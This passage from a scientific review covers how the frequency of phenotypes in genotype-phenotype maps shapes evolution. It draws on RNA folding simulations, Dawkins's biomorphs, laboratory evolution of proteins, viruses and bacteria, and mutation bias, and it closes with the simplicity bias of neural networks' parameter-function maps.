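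It is less clear how much this helps a population. Wagner simulated populations of 500 sequences in which every sequence mutated once per generation and any mutant that lost the structure died. He compared two structures, one about a thousand times as common as the other. After ten generations, populations with the common structure had on average 2,118 different structures within one mutation, and those with the rare one had 874. Individual sequences with the common structure tended to have fewer different structures within one mutation, but fewer of their mutants died, so these populations became more diverse.

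A network a thousand times larger gave about 2.4 times the variety. The gap might widen with more time, since ten generations is very short. But when Wagner repeated the experiment with 4,000 structures, the correlation between a structure's frequency and the variety within reach was only 0.27. A target's frequency should have a much larger effect, because in the discovery-time formula, the wait is inversely proportional to local frequency.

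### What mutations produce from a large network

Evolvability leaves out how often mutations produce each neighbour. Cowperthwaite and colleagues therefore measured the share of a structure's non-neutral mutations that leads to each of the other structures, the quantity w from the previous section. For each target structure, they summed these shares over all starting structures of 12 letters. The total rose steeply with the target's frequency, which accounted for 89% of the variation in the total on a logarithmic scale.

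They also calculated how evenly each structure's non-neutral mutations are spread over its neighbours. The spread was less even for common structures. These have more neighbours, but most of their non-neutral mutations lead to only a few of them, which tend to be common too. A structure with 50 neighbours can produce less variety in practice than one with ten if 90% of the first structure's non-neutral mutations lead to the same two neighbours.

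Cowperthwaite and colleagues then simulated evolution on the 12-letter map. Each population had 1,000 members and produced about one mutant every three generations. They chose ten starting structures and twelve targets, ranging from very common to very rare, and ran 20 populations for every pair. Fitness rose with resemblance to the target, and each population had a million generations to produce the target structure.

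The table compares the results with those of Wagner's search for a chosen structure. A negative number in his rows means a shorter search, and a positive number in the last row means more frequent success.

| Simulation | Correlation with the start | Correlation with the target's frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner: length of the search from single sequences | 0.01 (robustness), 0.006 (frequency) | −0.21 |
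| Wagner: length of the search, averaged over 100 sequences per starting structure | −0.04 (robustness), −0.014 (frequency) | −0.34 |
| Cowperthwaite and colleagues: success within a million generations | −0.023 (frequency) | 0.76 |

In both studies the target's frequency mattered and the starting point hardly did, even though both searches were guided towards the target. Wagner rejected any mutation that took a walk further from the target, and Cowperthwaite's populations gained fitness as they came to resemble it. Such guidance should make a rare target easier to find, which may be one reason Wagner's correlations are modest.

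In Cowperthwaite's failed runs, the target never appeared. This rules out survival of the flattest as the explanation, because that would require the target to appear and then lose to a competitor.

The time to reach a target averaged about 339,000 generations and did not correlate significantly with the target's frequency, which seems to contradict the frequency account. But runs that never reached their target have no arrival time, so the comparison excludes the slowest searches, which were mostly for rare targets. Populations also passed through other structures on the way, while the discovery-time formula covers only a single step from one network to the next.

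Cowperthwaite and colleagues concluded that large neutral networks are more likely to impede evolution than to help it. Populations spent longer on common structures, which have large networks, and the failed runs mostly ended on them. But populations that began on a large network succeeded as often as those that began on a small one, perhaps because they all soon drifted onto common structures. The simulations show that large networks are hard to leave, but not that starting on one is a disadvantage.

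### Global and local frequency

For sequences of 12 letters, an average structure has about 43 of the other 58 within one mutation of its sequences, so a common structure is unlikely to be out of reach. Longer molecules are a better test. Schaper and Louis folded all 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 letters, which took about a year of processor time and gave 11,219 structures. They then traced the third most common structure's largest connected network, which has about 460 million sequences.

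Single mutations from this network lead to 8,639 structures, counting the starting structure. Local frequencies vary over many orders of magnitude. At the lower limit, only one of about 28 billion possible mutations from the network produces the new structure.

Schaper and Louis let a population of 100 drift on the network for two billion generations, with one mutant about every 50 generations. The most common new structures appeared within about a thousand generations. At the end, 3,705 (43%) of the structures that the population could have reached by a single mutation had not appeared. The population had produced only about 40 million mutants, so it had little chance of finding a structure that one mutation in billions produces. Schaper and Louis estimated that finding all the reachable structures would take more than 10 trillion generations.

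Local frequency predicted the order of discovery well, although structures with almost the same local frequency could differ about tenfold in how long they took to appear. A single correction factor, equivalent to treating the 100 individuals as seven independent explorers, made the formula's predictions agree with the observed times for nearly all the structures.

Global frequency was a poorer guide. No single mutation from anywhere on the network produces any of the remaining 2,580 structures. Many of those that are common in the map as a whole never appeared, while structures with a much lower global frequency did. Only four of the 2,580 typically appeared during the simulation. They were among the most common, and they appeared about when one would expect offspring with two simultaneous mutations to matter.

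Network structure therefore determines which new phenotypes a population can reach in one step, and local frequency determines roughly how soon each appears. Global frequency approximates local frequency only for phenotypes that border the network.

How much this matters depends on the map. In the 20-letter RNA example, 23% of structures were unreachable. In the biomorphs, a set of computer-drawn figures, more than 99.99% can be unreachable.

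### Dawkins's biomorphs

Richard Dawkins introduced biomorphs in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to demonstrate the power of selection. A biomorph is a symmetrical branching figure that a short program draws from nine whole numbers, called its genes. Eight genes set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets how many times the figure branches. Dawkins bred insect-like and tree-like shapes by choosing his favourite from each generation of mutants.

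*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) uses the same figures to study which shapes mutation produces for selection to act on. The study allowed seven values for each of the first eight genes and eight for the ninth, which gives about 46 million genotypes. To decide which figures count as the same, it redrew each one on a grid of 30 by 30 pixels, which left about 9.8 million phenotypes. Some phenotypes have around 100,000 genotypes or more, but about nine million have only two.

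Simple figures are common because a figure that branches only once or twice doesn't use all of its genes. Each unused gene can take any of its seven values without changing the drawing, so it multiplies the number of genotypes that produce the figure by seven. The bias also remains when the ninth gene is fixed. For instance, any genotype whose sideways genes are all zero produces a plain vertical line.

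Martin and colleagues relate this to a more general argument about programs. Suppose a monkey typing at random must produce "01" repeated 500 times. Typing the string directly takes 1,000 correct keystrokes, but a computer that runs whatever the monkey types can produce it from an instruction of about 21 characters. Outputs with short descriptions are therefore far more likely than others. Biomorph genes are much more limited than a programming language, but the figures they produce follow the same pattern, and none is both complex and frequent.

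In Martin and colleagues' first simulation, all biomorphs were equally fit, and a population of 2,000 drifted for 100,000 generations at a high mutation rate. Of the three figures they tracked, the one with the highest global frequency appeared in about seven individuals per generation, the intermediate one about once every 28 generations, and the rarest twice in the whole run. Global frequency predicted these rates well because the population could move freely over the map. The pattern was similar when only tree-like figures could survive.

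The second simulation raced a common phenotype against a rarer, fitter one, as Schaper and Louis did with 12-letter RNA. In the RNA race, the common structure was much more likely to fix, even when the rare one had a far larger fitness advantage. Higher mutation rates helped the rare structure, but when its advantage was modest, they helped only up to a point.

In the biomorph race, selection was stronger. The common figure was about 16 times as frequent as the rare one globally but 51 times as likely to arise by mutation from the starting network, so local and global frequency differed here too. Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 populations of 500 individuals for each combination of advantages. The rare figure seldom appeared before one of the two had fixed, and its own fitness did not affect how often it did. It did somewhat better when the common figure had only a small advantage, because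 the common figure took longer to fix. When the rare figure did appear, it usually went on to win.

Selection still had a large effect on the result. It drove every population to one of the two fitter figures, and the rare one won most often when its advantage was much larger than the other's. But selection could favour the rare figure only in the few runs that produced it.

In the third scenario, the search takes many steps and selection has the advantage. Dawkins had bred an insect-shaped biomorph without recording its genes, and he struggled to find it again. Martin and colleagues chose a beetle-shaped figure and worked out a shortest route to it from a dot, 13 mutations long. With 18 possible mutations at each step, the chance of following this exact route at random is about 5 in 10^17. Many other routes also lead to the beetle, and a randomly drawn genotype has about a 9 in 100 million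 chance of producing it. But if every intermediate figure is fitter than the one before, selection can keep each correct step, which makes the search much easier.

Wagner's networks also help here, because Martin and colleagues found another route on which many mutations leave the figure unchanged. This route takes more mutations but passes through fewer figures, so fewer changes need to be improvements. Martin and colleagues illustrated these routes without simulating a population on them, so they have not measured selection's advantage in this scenario, only argued for it.

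The frequency account does little to predict which of the complex biomorphs will appear. Most of the figures that Dawkins discusses in his book are complex and probably have about two genotypes each, so no strong bias favors one over another. There is also little bias in which figure appears next once a population has a complex one, because its two genotypes have at most 36 possible mutations in total, and these typically lead to at least ten different figures.

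Single mutations from a figure with about 3,500 genotypes led to only 261 other figures, out of nearly ten million. Most of these had frequencies within a factor of 100 of the starting figure's. The range is restricted because each mutation in this model changes one gene by a single unit, so a figure can gain or lose only one round of branching at a time. Among the 261, the more frequent figures still tended to arise more often.

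### Paths that lead uphill

The biomorph race was artificial in a way that favours the frequency account. All but three phenotypes were lethal, so a population that fixed the common one could not evolve further. In a full map, it would have many viable neighbours, and a common but mediocre phenotype might lead to a better one.

Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022), in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, tested how often a path leads to the fittest phenotype through mutations that are each neutral or an improvement. They used models of RNA structure, protein folding and protein complexes, gave the phenotypes random fitness values, and made a randomly chosen target the fittest. Such paths existed from almost any starting phenotype, even though random fitness values don't indicate which direction leads to the target. This result may be the best argument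 for the importance of networks.

Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, derived a simple reason for this. A population is stuck on a connected network if its phenotype is fitter than all ε phenotypes that border the network. When fitness is random, each of these ε + 1 phenotypes is equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance of being stuck is

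1 / (ε + 1)

A single 20-letter RNA sequence has 60 neighbours. If each had its own random fitness and no mutations were neutral, the sequence would have a 1 in 61 chance of being stuck with no fitter neighbour. The large network that Schaper and Louis traced borders 8,638 other structures, so its chance of being stuck is 1 in 8,639.

ε is Wagner's evolvability, counted for one connected network. It was a poor predictor of which phenotype appears first, but here it determines whether a population can keep improving. Robustness matters only indirectly, because robust phenotypes tend to have larger networks with more neighbours.

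Simulated searches on random landscapes also often succeed. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* compares the normal pairing rules of RNA with nine alternatives, using 200 random landscapes for each set of rules and 1,000 simulated searches per landscape. With the normal rules and two of the alternatives, an average of more than 80% of searches reached the highest fitness. Three other sets averaged more than 70%, and the remaining four averaged less.

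### Why a path may take too long

An uphill path can exist without any population following it in the time available. The 3,705 structures that Schaper and Louis's population failed to find in two billion generations were all one mutation away from its network. If any of them had been fitter, a path of neutral steps and one final improvement would have led to it. Each of Cowperthwaite's populations also had a path of neutral and beneficial mutations to its target, but many had not found the target after a million generations.

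The 2026 review by Srivastava and colleagues makes this distinction central. A large neutral network offers many exits, but a population may drift for a very long time before it finds one that leads to higher fitness. The review calls such a network an entropic trap. Greenbury and colleagues partly allowed for this problem by ending the search for a path once it exceeded a set length. They also measured how often simulated populations reached the target. For RNA structures found in living things, populations reached it about as often as paths existed, which is good evidence that populations can sometimes follow these paths.

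When similar biomorphs had similar fitness, there was an uphill path to most targets, but very few evolving populations reached them. In simulations that the review describes, 68% of searches on average ended on a local peak and 32% were still wandering after a million steps. The authors suggest that the small steps biomorph genes can take and the bias towards simple figures may both contribute.

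Even a landscape with a single peak can take too long to climb. The review cites a mathematical example by the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev in which the genotype has only 120 positions. Selection always moves uphill and never gets stuck, but at one improvement per second the climb would take longer than the age of the universe. Nobody knows whether landscapes like this occur in nature.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose to measure outcomes directly. For each peak, they multiply the probability that evolution ends there by the peak's fitness relative to that of the highest peak, then subtract the sum from one. Suppose a landscape has two peaks, with relative fitness 1 and 0.6. If 80% of populations end at the higher peak and the rest at the lower, the measure is 1 − (0.8 + 0.12) = 0.08. If only 20% end at the higher peak, it is 1 − (0.2 + 0.48) = 0.32. The peaks are the same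 in both cases, and both may be reachable, but a bias in what mutation produces can change how many populations arrive at each.

The measure doesn't record how long populations take to reach new phenotypes, which matters if the environment changes first. The existence of paths supports Wagner's optimism about innovation if the environment is stable and time is unlimited, but when time is limited, local frequency has more influence on which phenotypes a population finds.

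### Genotypes with several phenotypes

All of these simulations give each genotype exactly one phenotype. Real RNA molecules switch between several structures, spending more time in some than in others. If this switching blurred the differences between common and rare phenotypes, the frequency account would apply mainly to simplified models.

Martin (2026), in *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps*, measured how much phenotype frequencies differ when each genotype produces a mixture of phenotypes. A phenotype's frequency is then its average share across all genotypes. In maps of RNA structure and of self-assembling tiles that imitate protein complexes, frequencies still varied over several orders of magnitude. In a simplified model of protein folding, they varied much less. About 62% of sequences in that model have two or more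 equally stable lowest-energy structures, so many sequences have no dominant phenotype.

Martin also built an artificial map in which she could adjust the mixing. Each phenotype has an energy G that depends on the genotype, and its share of the mixture is proportional to

e^(−G/T)

When T is close to zero, a genotype almost always produces its lowest-energy phenotype, as in the older models. As T rises, it produces phenotypes in more equal shares and the frequency bias weakens. The bias disappears only in the limit of very large T, where every genotype produces every phenotype equally often.

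Strong mixing also makes Wagner's measure less useful. In the protein-folding model, every phenotype had an evolvability within 4% of the maximum, since almost any phenotype could arise next to any other. The number of possible neighbours therefore barely differs between starting phenotypes, but new phenotypes still differ in frequency, which makes some more likely to arise than others. Martin measured the maps but did not simulate populations evolving on them, so whether these differences would set the order of discovery is still untested.

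## Tests on natural molecules and in laboratory evolution

If common phenotypes tend to arrive first and stay, the RNA molecules in living cells should mostly have common structures. Researchers can check this by folding random sequences on a computer and comparing the resulting structures with those of natural RNAs in public databases. Laboratory evolution allows a more direct test, because the experimenter chooses the starting molecule and can watch how it evolves.

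### Natural RNA and random sequences

Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* for molecules of six lengths, from 40 to 126 letters. They took natural sequences from RNAcentral, a database of non-coding RNA, which acts in the cell directly instead of carrying instructions for a protein. They removed duplicates and predicted each molecule's structure with a standard folding program, then did the same for one to five million random sequences of each length.

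A single extra pair of letters makes a new structure, and few exact structures occur more than once in a database, so their natural frequencies cannot be measured. Dingle and colleagues therefore grouped structures into coarser "shapes". For the four longer lengths, a shape records only how the helices (the paired stretches) sit next to or inside one another. The cloverleaf of transfer RNA, for instance, becomes one helix enclosing three others. For the two shorter lengths, they used a finer grouping that also records bulges and other interruptions in a helix.

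| Length | Natural sequences | Natural shapes | Possible shapes (estimate) | Correlation with random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,160 | 18 | 10^4 | 0.92 |
| 55 | 8,619 | 63 | 10^7 | 0.93 |
| 70 | 78,075 | 16 | 10^6 | 0.94 |
| 85 | 76,143 | 25 | 10^8 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 20,314 | 35 | 10^9 | 0.95 |
| 126 | 14,318 | 68 | 10^12 | 0.92 |

The last column compares each shape's frequency in nature with its frequency among random sequences, on a logarithmic scale. The million random sequences produced 224 of the 225 natural shapes, although they are only about one in 10^70 of the possible 126-letter sequences.

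The number of natural shapes is small partly because the sample is small, since 8,619 sequences can't have ten million shapes. Even five million random sequences of 55 letters produced only 183 shapes. The findings that need explaining are that the natural shapes are the common ones and that they occur in roughly the proportions expected from random sequences.

Dingle and colleagues also describe an earlier study that compared natural RNAs with two kinds of random sample. Randomly chosen *sequences* produce molecules with much the same distributions of helix number and robustness as natural ones, whereas a sample of *structures*, each equally likely to be chosen, matches poorly. The large networks of natural molecules leave open whether selection favoured robust structures because they are good starting points for innovation. If it had, natural RNAs should be more robust than random sequences,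 and they are not noticeably so.

Cowperthwaite and colleagues looked for the same bias indirectly in 2008. In their complete maps of short RNAs, structures with long unbroken helices tended to be common, so they used a score for unbroken helices to estimate how common a longer structure is. They compared natural molecules from 239 families in the Rfam database with 500 shuffled versions of each sequence, and the natural molecules scored higher. Given one natural and one shuffled molecule, the score would identify the natural one 82% of the time. Thermostability, which natural selection might favour for its own sake, would do so only 62% of the time.

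Cowperthwaite and colleagues took this as support for their "ascent of the abundant", but the support is weaker than it seems because shuffled sequences are themselves a random sample and so already favour common structures. If natural molecules favour them even more, something besides the number of genotypes is probably responsible, and selection is the obvious candidate. Cowperthwaite and colleagues thought that both selection and the bias in what mutation produces had contributed.

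The same question arises for visible traits. Malone and colleagues (2025) built a computer model of leaf development in which simpler leaf shapes arise more easily. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the model showed that this bias could explain trends in leaf evolution even without selection. However, selection could still have produced the same trends.

### Other explanations for the match

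A database of natural molecules contains those that survived, usually with no record of which arrived first. Many entries are also related by descent, so a shape can be common because one successful molecule spread to many species.

The match could also arise without the order of arrival playing any part. If shape made no difference to fitness, a drifting population would, over a very long time, spend about as long on any one sequence as on any other, so each shape would turn up in proportion to its number of sequences. Dingle and colleagues reply that structure is widely thought to matter for what an RNA does. They suggest that evolution settles on the first structure that is good enough for a job, then improves the sequence without changing the structure much. This would explain the match, but the database isn't enough to confirm that it happened.

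Selection might also favour some property that common structures share. Random sequences fold into structures that are more robust and have fewer helices than structures picked with equal probability, and Dingle and colleagues accept that these features may be useful. But to explain the whole pattern, selection would have to favour structures in nearly the same proportions as random sampling produces them, over several orders of magnitude. That would be a remarkable coincidence, which is the best reason to think that the bias in what mutation produces explains most of the pattern.

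The grouping of structures also matters. For RNAs of 55 letters, Dingle and colleagues got much the same result at all five levels of detail their method offers, although finer levels needed more random sequences, about ten million at the finest level compared with ten thousand at the coarsest. But even the finest level is coarser than an exact structure, and the coarse shapes ignore helix length. Natural RNAs could therefore match random sequences in shape and still have longer unbroken helices, which would reconcile this study with Cowperthwaite's. The match is in the molecules' general architecture, and selection may have shaped many of the details.

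The database could be biased by what researchers like to study. The shape of transfer RNA, for example, is clearly over-represented. Dingle and colleagues found similar patterns in Rfam, where the structures come from aligning related sequences rather than from a folding program. Their results changed little when they varied the proportions of C and G in the random sequences or included structures with energies close to the lowest. They argue that collection biases would be unlikely to produce such good agreement by accident.

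### Stable proteins

Laboratory experiments can compare a robust starting point with a fragile one. Different experiments measure how fast a population adapts, how many useful variants it produces, or which variant appears first.

*Protein stability promotes evolvability* (Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues, 2006) compared two versions of the enzyme cytochrome P450 BM3. They differed at 8 of 464 amino acids and had nearly the same activity, but one lost its structure at around 47 °C and the other at around 62 °C. Most mutations make a protein less stable, so the more stable version can absorb more of them before it stops folding. Bloom and colleagues mutated both genes in the same way, with an average of 4.5 changes per gene. Of the mutants they checked, 61% of those from the more stable parent still folded, compared with 33% of those from the other.

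They then tested mutants on five new substrates (the chemicals an enzyme acts on), with 8,160 combinations of mutant and substrate for each parent. The stable parent produced 13 mutants with new or improved activity, and the other produced four. These numbers are small. If both parents were equally likely to produce such mutants, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

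One of the 13 could act on the painkiller naproxen, and its mechanism is clear. The mutation puts a positive charge into the enzyme's binding pocket, which attracts the negatively charged drug. It also makes the enzyme unfold at a temperature about 8 °C lower. This did no serious harm in the stable parent, but the same mutation in the less stable parent produced only inactive, misfolded protein.

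The experiment counted useful variants after one round of mutation. It had no evolving population, so it can't show how long a new function would take to appear or which would appear first. It shows that robustness can help in a way that Wagner's work on RNA did not cover. In the RNA map, a mutation that keeps the old structure can't also give a new one, and using the formula (1 − ρ)w with w fixed assumes the same. But an enzyme can keep its fold and gain a new function. Extra stability rescues mutants that would otherwise unfold, including some with a new function, so the local frequency of that function can rise with robustness.

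Bloom and colleagues could not tell whether mutations that give new functions are especially destabilising. If they are, extra stability would help them more than it helps other mutations. Tokuriki, Stricher and colleagues (2008), in *How Protein Stability and New Functions Trade Off*, calculated the effects on stability of 548 mutations that had arisen in the laboratory evolution of 22 enzymes. Those that altered function reduced stability by 0.9 kilocalories per mole on average, compared with 1.3 for all possible mutations in the same enzymes. Extra stability therefore seems to help by making mutations in general easier to tolerate.

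Protein stability does not always help evolution. *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability* reports the opposite in phage λ, a virus that infects bacteria. Mutations that stabilised the protein the virus uses to recognise its host made it, on average, less able to evolve to use a new receptor. Destabilising mutations restored that ability.

### A virus under heat shock

McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008), in *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, measured adaptation in evolving populations of φ6, another virus that infects bacteria. They took their strains from an earlier experiment of 300 generations, in which one virus usually infected each cell in some populations, and two or three did in others. When viruses share a cell, a working protein from one can make up for a faulty protein from another, which weakens selection for robustness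 in each virus. The strains that had shared cells were indeed more fragile.

McBride and colleagues started 12 virus populations from robust strains and 12 from fragile ones. Every fifth generation for 50 generations, they exposed the viruses to 45 °C for five minutes. Survival was similarly low in the two groups at first, at 15% and 13%. By the end, it had improved significantly more in the robust group (P = 0.016).

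In a control experiment without heat shock, the groups did not differ in how their heat tolerance changed. McBride and colleagues also tested whether the robust strains mutated faster. They counted mutants resistant to a chemical that kills the virus and found no significant difference. But an earlier test had found more mutants able to infect new hosts among the robust strains, so they did not rule out faster mutation as an explanation.

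The weakest part of the evidence is the difference in robustness between the two groups. The earlier experiment had shown a clear difference among 60 strains. In the 24 that McBride and colleagues used, random mutations reduced the fitness of the fragile strains about three times as much as that of the robust strains on a logarithmic scale, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.13). The two groups also had different histories and may have differed genetically in other ways that affected heat tolerance.

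Goldhill, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Evolvability and robustness in populations of RNA virus Φ6*, again found that robust populations adapted faster, and they used sequencing to trace the heat tolerance to a key mutation in one gene. Both studies measured how fast populations adapted and did not set out to measure variety, which is what Wagner means by evolvability.

### An RNA enzyme with stored variation

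*Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme* (Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner, 2011) reports the experiment closest to Wagner's mechanism. Cryptic variation consists of genetic differences that do not affect the phenotype until the environment or the rest of the genotype changes. Such differences can build up during neutral drift.

Hayden and colleagues let two populations of an RNA enzyme mutate for ten generations while selecting for its original reaction. Activity stayed the same, but by the end fewer than 1% of the molecules in the sample had the original sequence. They then selected for activity on a chemically altered substrate, using a third population started from the original pool as the control. At generation 5, where the gap was widest, the two populations that had already accumulated mutations had adapted about eight times and six times as fast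 as the control.

Sequencing showed why. In one of the drifted populations, activity rose mainly through a variant with four mutations. None of the four gave a significant advantage in the original reaction, but most did little enough harm to persist. When the substrate changed, some molecules already had two or three of the four. In the control population, no sampled molecule had three in the first generation, and only 0.2% had all four by generation 8.

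Each population had about 10^13 molecules, so practically every possible single mutation must have been present at once. Combining four of them was the slow part. The formulas for discovery time apply to targets one mutation away, and they leave out this advantage of drift.

The experiment measured how fast the populations adapted and identified the variants that spread. It did not vary robustness, because all three populations began with the same enzyme and differed only in how much variation they had stored. It had only one control population, so it is hard to say how much the speed of adaptation varies by chance.

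### Strong selection and a new colour

In *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) put the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein into bacteria and evolved it for four rounds in twelve populations, four under strong selection, four under weak selection and four under no selection. Under strong selection, only the brightest 20% or so of cells survived each round. Under weak selection, any cell that glowed above the background level survived. All twelve populations then went through four rounds of selection for green fluorescence, in which only the top 0.01% of cells survived.

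The strongly selected populations became green faster than the weakly selected ones, even though the weakly selected populations had more mutations and more genetic variety, which should have given them an advantage. Only two mutations shifted the colour, and both spread in all twelve populations. When selection for green began, neither mutation was more common in the strongly selected populations, and one was significantly rarer there.

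Strong selection had favoured changes elsewhere in the protein that made it fold more reliably, so it could tolerate extra mutations. Other mutations arose about 400 times as often as the two colour-changing ones, so a gene with a colour-changing mutation usually picked up others too, many of them harmful. Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation by mutating all the populations again before selecting for green. The strongly selected populations then contained 3.8 times as many variants with high green fluorescence as the weakly selected ones, and 326 times as many as those without selection.

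The experiment supports Wagner's general claim that robustness speeds up innovation, but the mechanism was not drift to varied neighbourhoods. The most varied populations did not adapt fastest. Starting robustness affected how quickly the colour-changing mutations spread, but not which mutations they were. The frequency account predicts this, although selection for a single colour was unlikely to reveal much about the order in which different phenotypes appear. Strong selection had also almost doubled the yellow fluorescence, so the populations differed in more than robustness.

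Selection for a new function can also reduce robustness. Hayden, Weikert and Wagner (2012), in *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme*, found that a population of RNA enzymes became less robust as it adapted, mainly because a fragile genotype took over.

### Bacteria that take the likeliest route

The best-studied case of arrival rates affecting evolution is in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In an undisturbed tube of broth, mutants called wrinkly spreaders repeatedly evolve and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. *Experimental evolution reveals hidden diversity in evolutionary pathways* (Lind, Farr and Rainey, 2015) reports that the responsible mutations always fell in the same three genetic pathways. When the researchers removed all three, the bacteria evolved the trait through 13 others, and the new mutants were about as fit as the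 usual ones.

Fitness therefore doesn't explain why evolution normally uses the same three pathways. A better explanation is the number of mutations that can activate each pathway. Some pathways have a gene that inhibits them, and many different mutations can disable that gene. Far fewer mutations can activate a pathway directly.

*Predicting mutational routes to new adaptive phenotypes* (Lind, Libby and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into mathematical models of the three usual pathways. The models predict how often evolution should follow each pathway and where the mutations should fall, and Lind and colleagues compared these predictions with measured mutation rates. Such forecasts are limited because individual mutations differ greatly in how often they occur. *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* estimates that the median rate could be less than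 a tenth of the average, because a few very frequent mutations raise the average. These differences make the exact mutation hard to predict, but they average out over a gene in which many mutations have the same effect.

### Mutation bias

Some experiments change arrival rates directly. Cano and colleagues describe one in which Horton and colleagues studied two strains of the same species that had lost the ability to swim. One strain regained it through the same single mutation more than 95% of the time, while the other used mutations in various genes. Horton and colleagues suspected a hotspot, a stretch of DNA where one particular mutation is unusually frequent. They removed the hotspot from the first strain and built it into the second, using only changes that leave the protein the same, and the two strains swapped patterns of mutation. This is strong evidence that a difference in arrival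 rate alone can decide which variant evolves.

Cano and colleagues review a second experiment, in which Couce and colleagues evolved 192 lines of *E. coli* under rising doses of an antibiotic. Some lines had a DNA repair defect that makes particular kinds of mutation more frequent, and their resistance mutations tended to be of those kinds.

Ordinary differences in mutation rate also affect which mutations evolve. Maclean and colleagues evolved 284 bacterial cultures in the presence of the antibiotic rifampicin and found 35 different resistance mutations. They measured the mutation rates of 11, which varied 30-fold. Each of these evolved roughly in proportion to its mutation rate, and the most frequent was not the fittest. Selection could do little to change which mutations were most frequent, because their estimated probability of fixation varied less than twofold, from 0.45 to 0.83.

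Similar biases appear outside the laboratory. Changes between A and G or between C and T are called transitions, and all other single-letter changes are transversions. There are twice as many possible transversions, so without a mutation bias we would expect one transition for every two transversions. In many species, though, the ratio of transitions to transversions is two to four times that. Stoltzfus and McCandlish collected amino acid changes that had evolved repeatedly in natural adaptations such as insecticide resistance and life at high altitude. They counted 132 transitions and 99 transversions, which is 2.7 times the expected ratio. In laboratory experiments the counts were 304 and 83.

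### The size of the biases

In origin-fixation reasoning, mutation bias and phenotype frequency both act through a phenotype's arrival rate, which is the sum of the rates of all the mutations that produce it. Mutation bias makes some terms in that sum larger, while a high local frequency adds more terms. One mutation that occurs ten times as often as usual therefore has the same effect as ten ordinary mutations that lead to the same phenotype. In either case, a rival phenotype with a tenth of the arrival rate needs about ten times the selective advantage for an even chance of fixing first.

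Selection can often offset a twofold or tenfold difference in frequency between phenotypes, but not the differences computed for RNA shapes. Those reach about ten orders of magnitude for molecules of 20 letters and, in an estimate that Dingle and colleagues cite, more than 50 for molecules of 100 letters. Even among the shapes that occur in nature, frequencies vary by four or five orders of magnitude, far more than the 30-fold range among Maclean's resistance mutations.

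If a twofold or tenfold bias can affect the outcome under selection, a millionfold bias should affect it much more, but this is an extrapolation. Most of the laboratory evidence also concerns different mutations that produce the same useful trait, such as resistance to one drug or a mat at the surface. The frequency account is a broader claim about which trait appears.

### An experiment that varies both

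None of these experiments independently varies both the robustness of the source and the frequency of the target. Zheng and colleagues changed the robustness of the source and kept the target the same, while Horton and colleagues changed how often a target mutation appeared and kept the protein the same.

An experiment could combine the two designs by taking a robust and a fragile version of a protein with equal activity, like those Bloom and colleagues had, and adding a hotspot for one useful mutation to half the copies of each. If the two effects are independent, a hotspot that raises the mutation's rate tenfold should shorten the wait for it about tenfold in both versions. Populations would have to be small enough that the mutation doesn't appear in every generation, or there would be no wait to measure.

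A fuller test needs two new phenotypes, one that many mutations produce and one that few do, with selection favoring both equally. If the common one is ten times as likely to arise from both the robust version and the fragile one, it should appear first in about ten out of eleven populations started from either version. To test Wagner's claim about variety as well, the experimenter would run some populations with a period of drift and some without, and record when each new phenotype first appeared.

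The naproxen mutation suggests that the two effects might not be independent. Only the stable enzyme could use the mutation, so robustness changed which functions were accessible. If this is common, the robustness of the starting protein could affect which phenotype appears first by changing the local frequencies.

A suitable map may already exist for RNA. *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation* describes two RNA enzymes with different structures, one that cuts itself and one that joins RNA molecules together. The researchers found two sequences, one for each enzyme, that worked and differed from each other at only 14 positions. They then made every combination of those differences (2^14, or 16,384 sequences) and measured both activities. With a map like this, one could choose starting sequences that do the same job but differ in robustness, and count how many of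 their neighbours do the other job.

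## Sampling experiments on neural networks

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. To train one, researchers usually start from random weights and apply stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD computes how the error on a small batch of labelled examples depends on the weights, then changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. A network generalises if it also gives the right answers for new examples. Researchers check this with a separate test set.

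Trained networks generalise surprisingly well. They often have many more weights than training examples, and they can fit even randomly assigned labels. For almost any training set, a network could therefore learn a vast number of functions that fit every example but are wrong about most other inputs. Many researchers think SGD is biased against these functions. Louis and his colleagues instead applied the frequency account to neural networks. They proposed that far more weight settings produce functions that generalise than functions that do not, so most reasonable search methods would find one that does.

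### The parameter-function map

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the *parameter-function map* as the rule that assigns to each setting of a network's weights the input-output function the network computes. A setting of the weights corresponds to a genotype, and a function to a phenotype. Phenotype frequency corresponds to the *prior probability* of a function, P(f), the chance that randomly drawn weights compute f. Since training usually starts from random weights, P(f) is also the chance that the network computes f before training begins.

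P(f) can differ between functions even for a single artificial neuron. One such neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and three weights, w₁, w₂ and b, each −1 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Three of the eight weight settings output 0 for every input, so that function has a P(f) of 3/8. The other five settings each compute a different function, with a P(f) of 1/8. Ten of the 16 possible functions of two inputs never appear.

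Valle Pérez and colleagues used a larger network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2^128 such lists, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can produce almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

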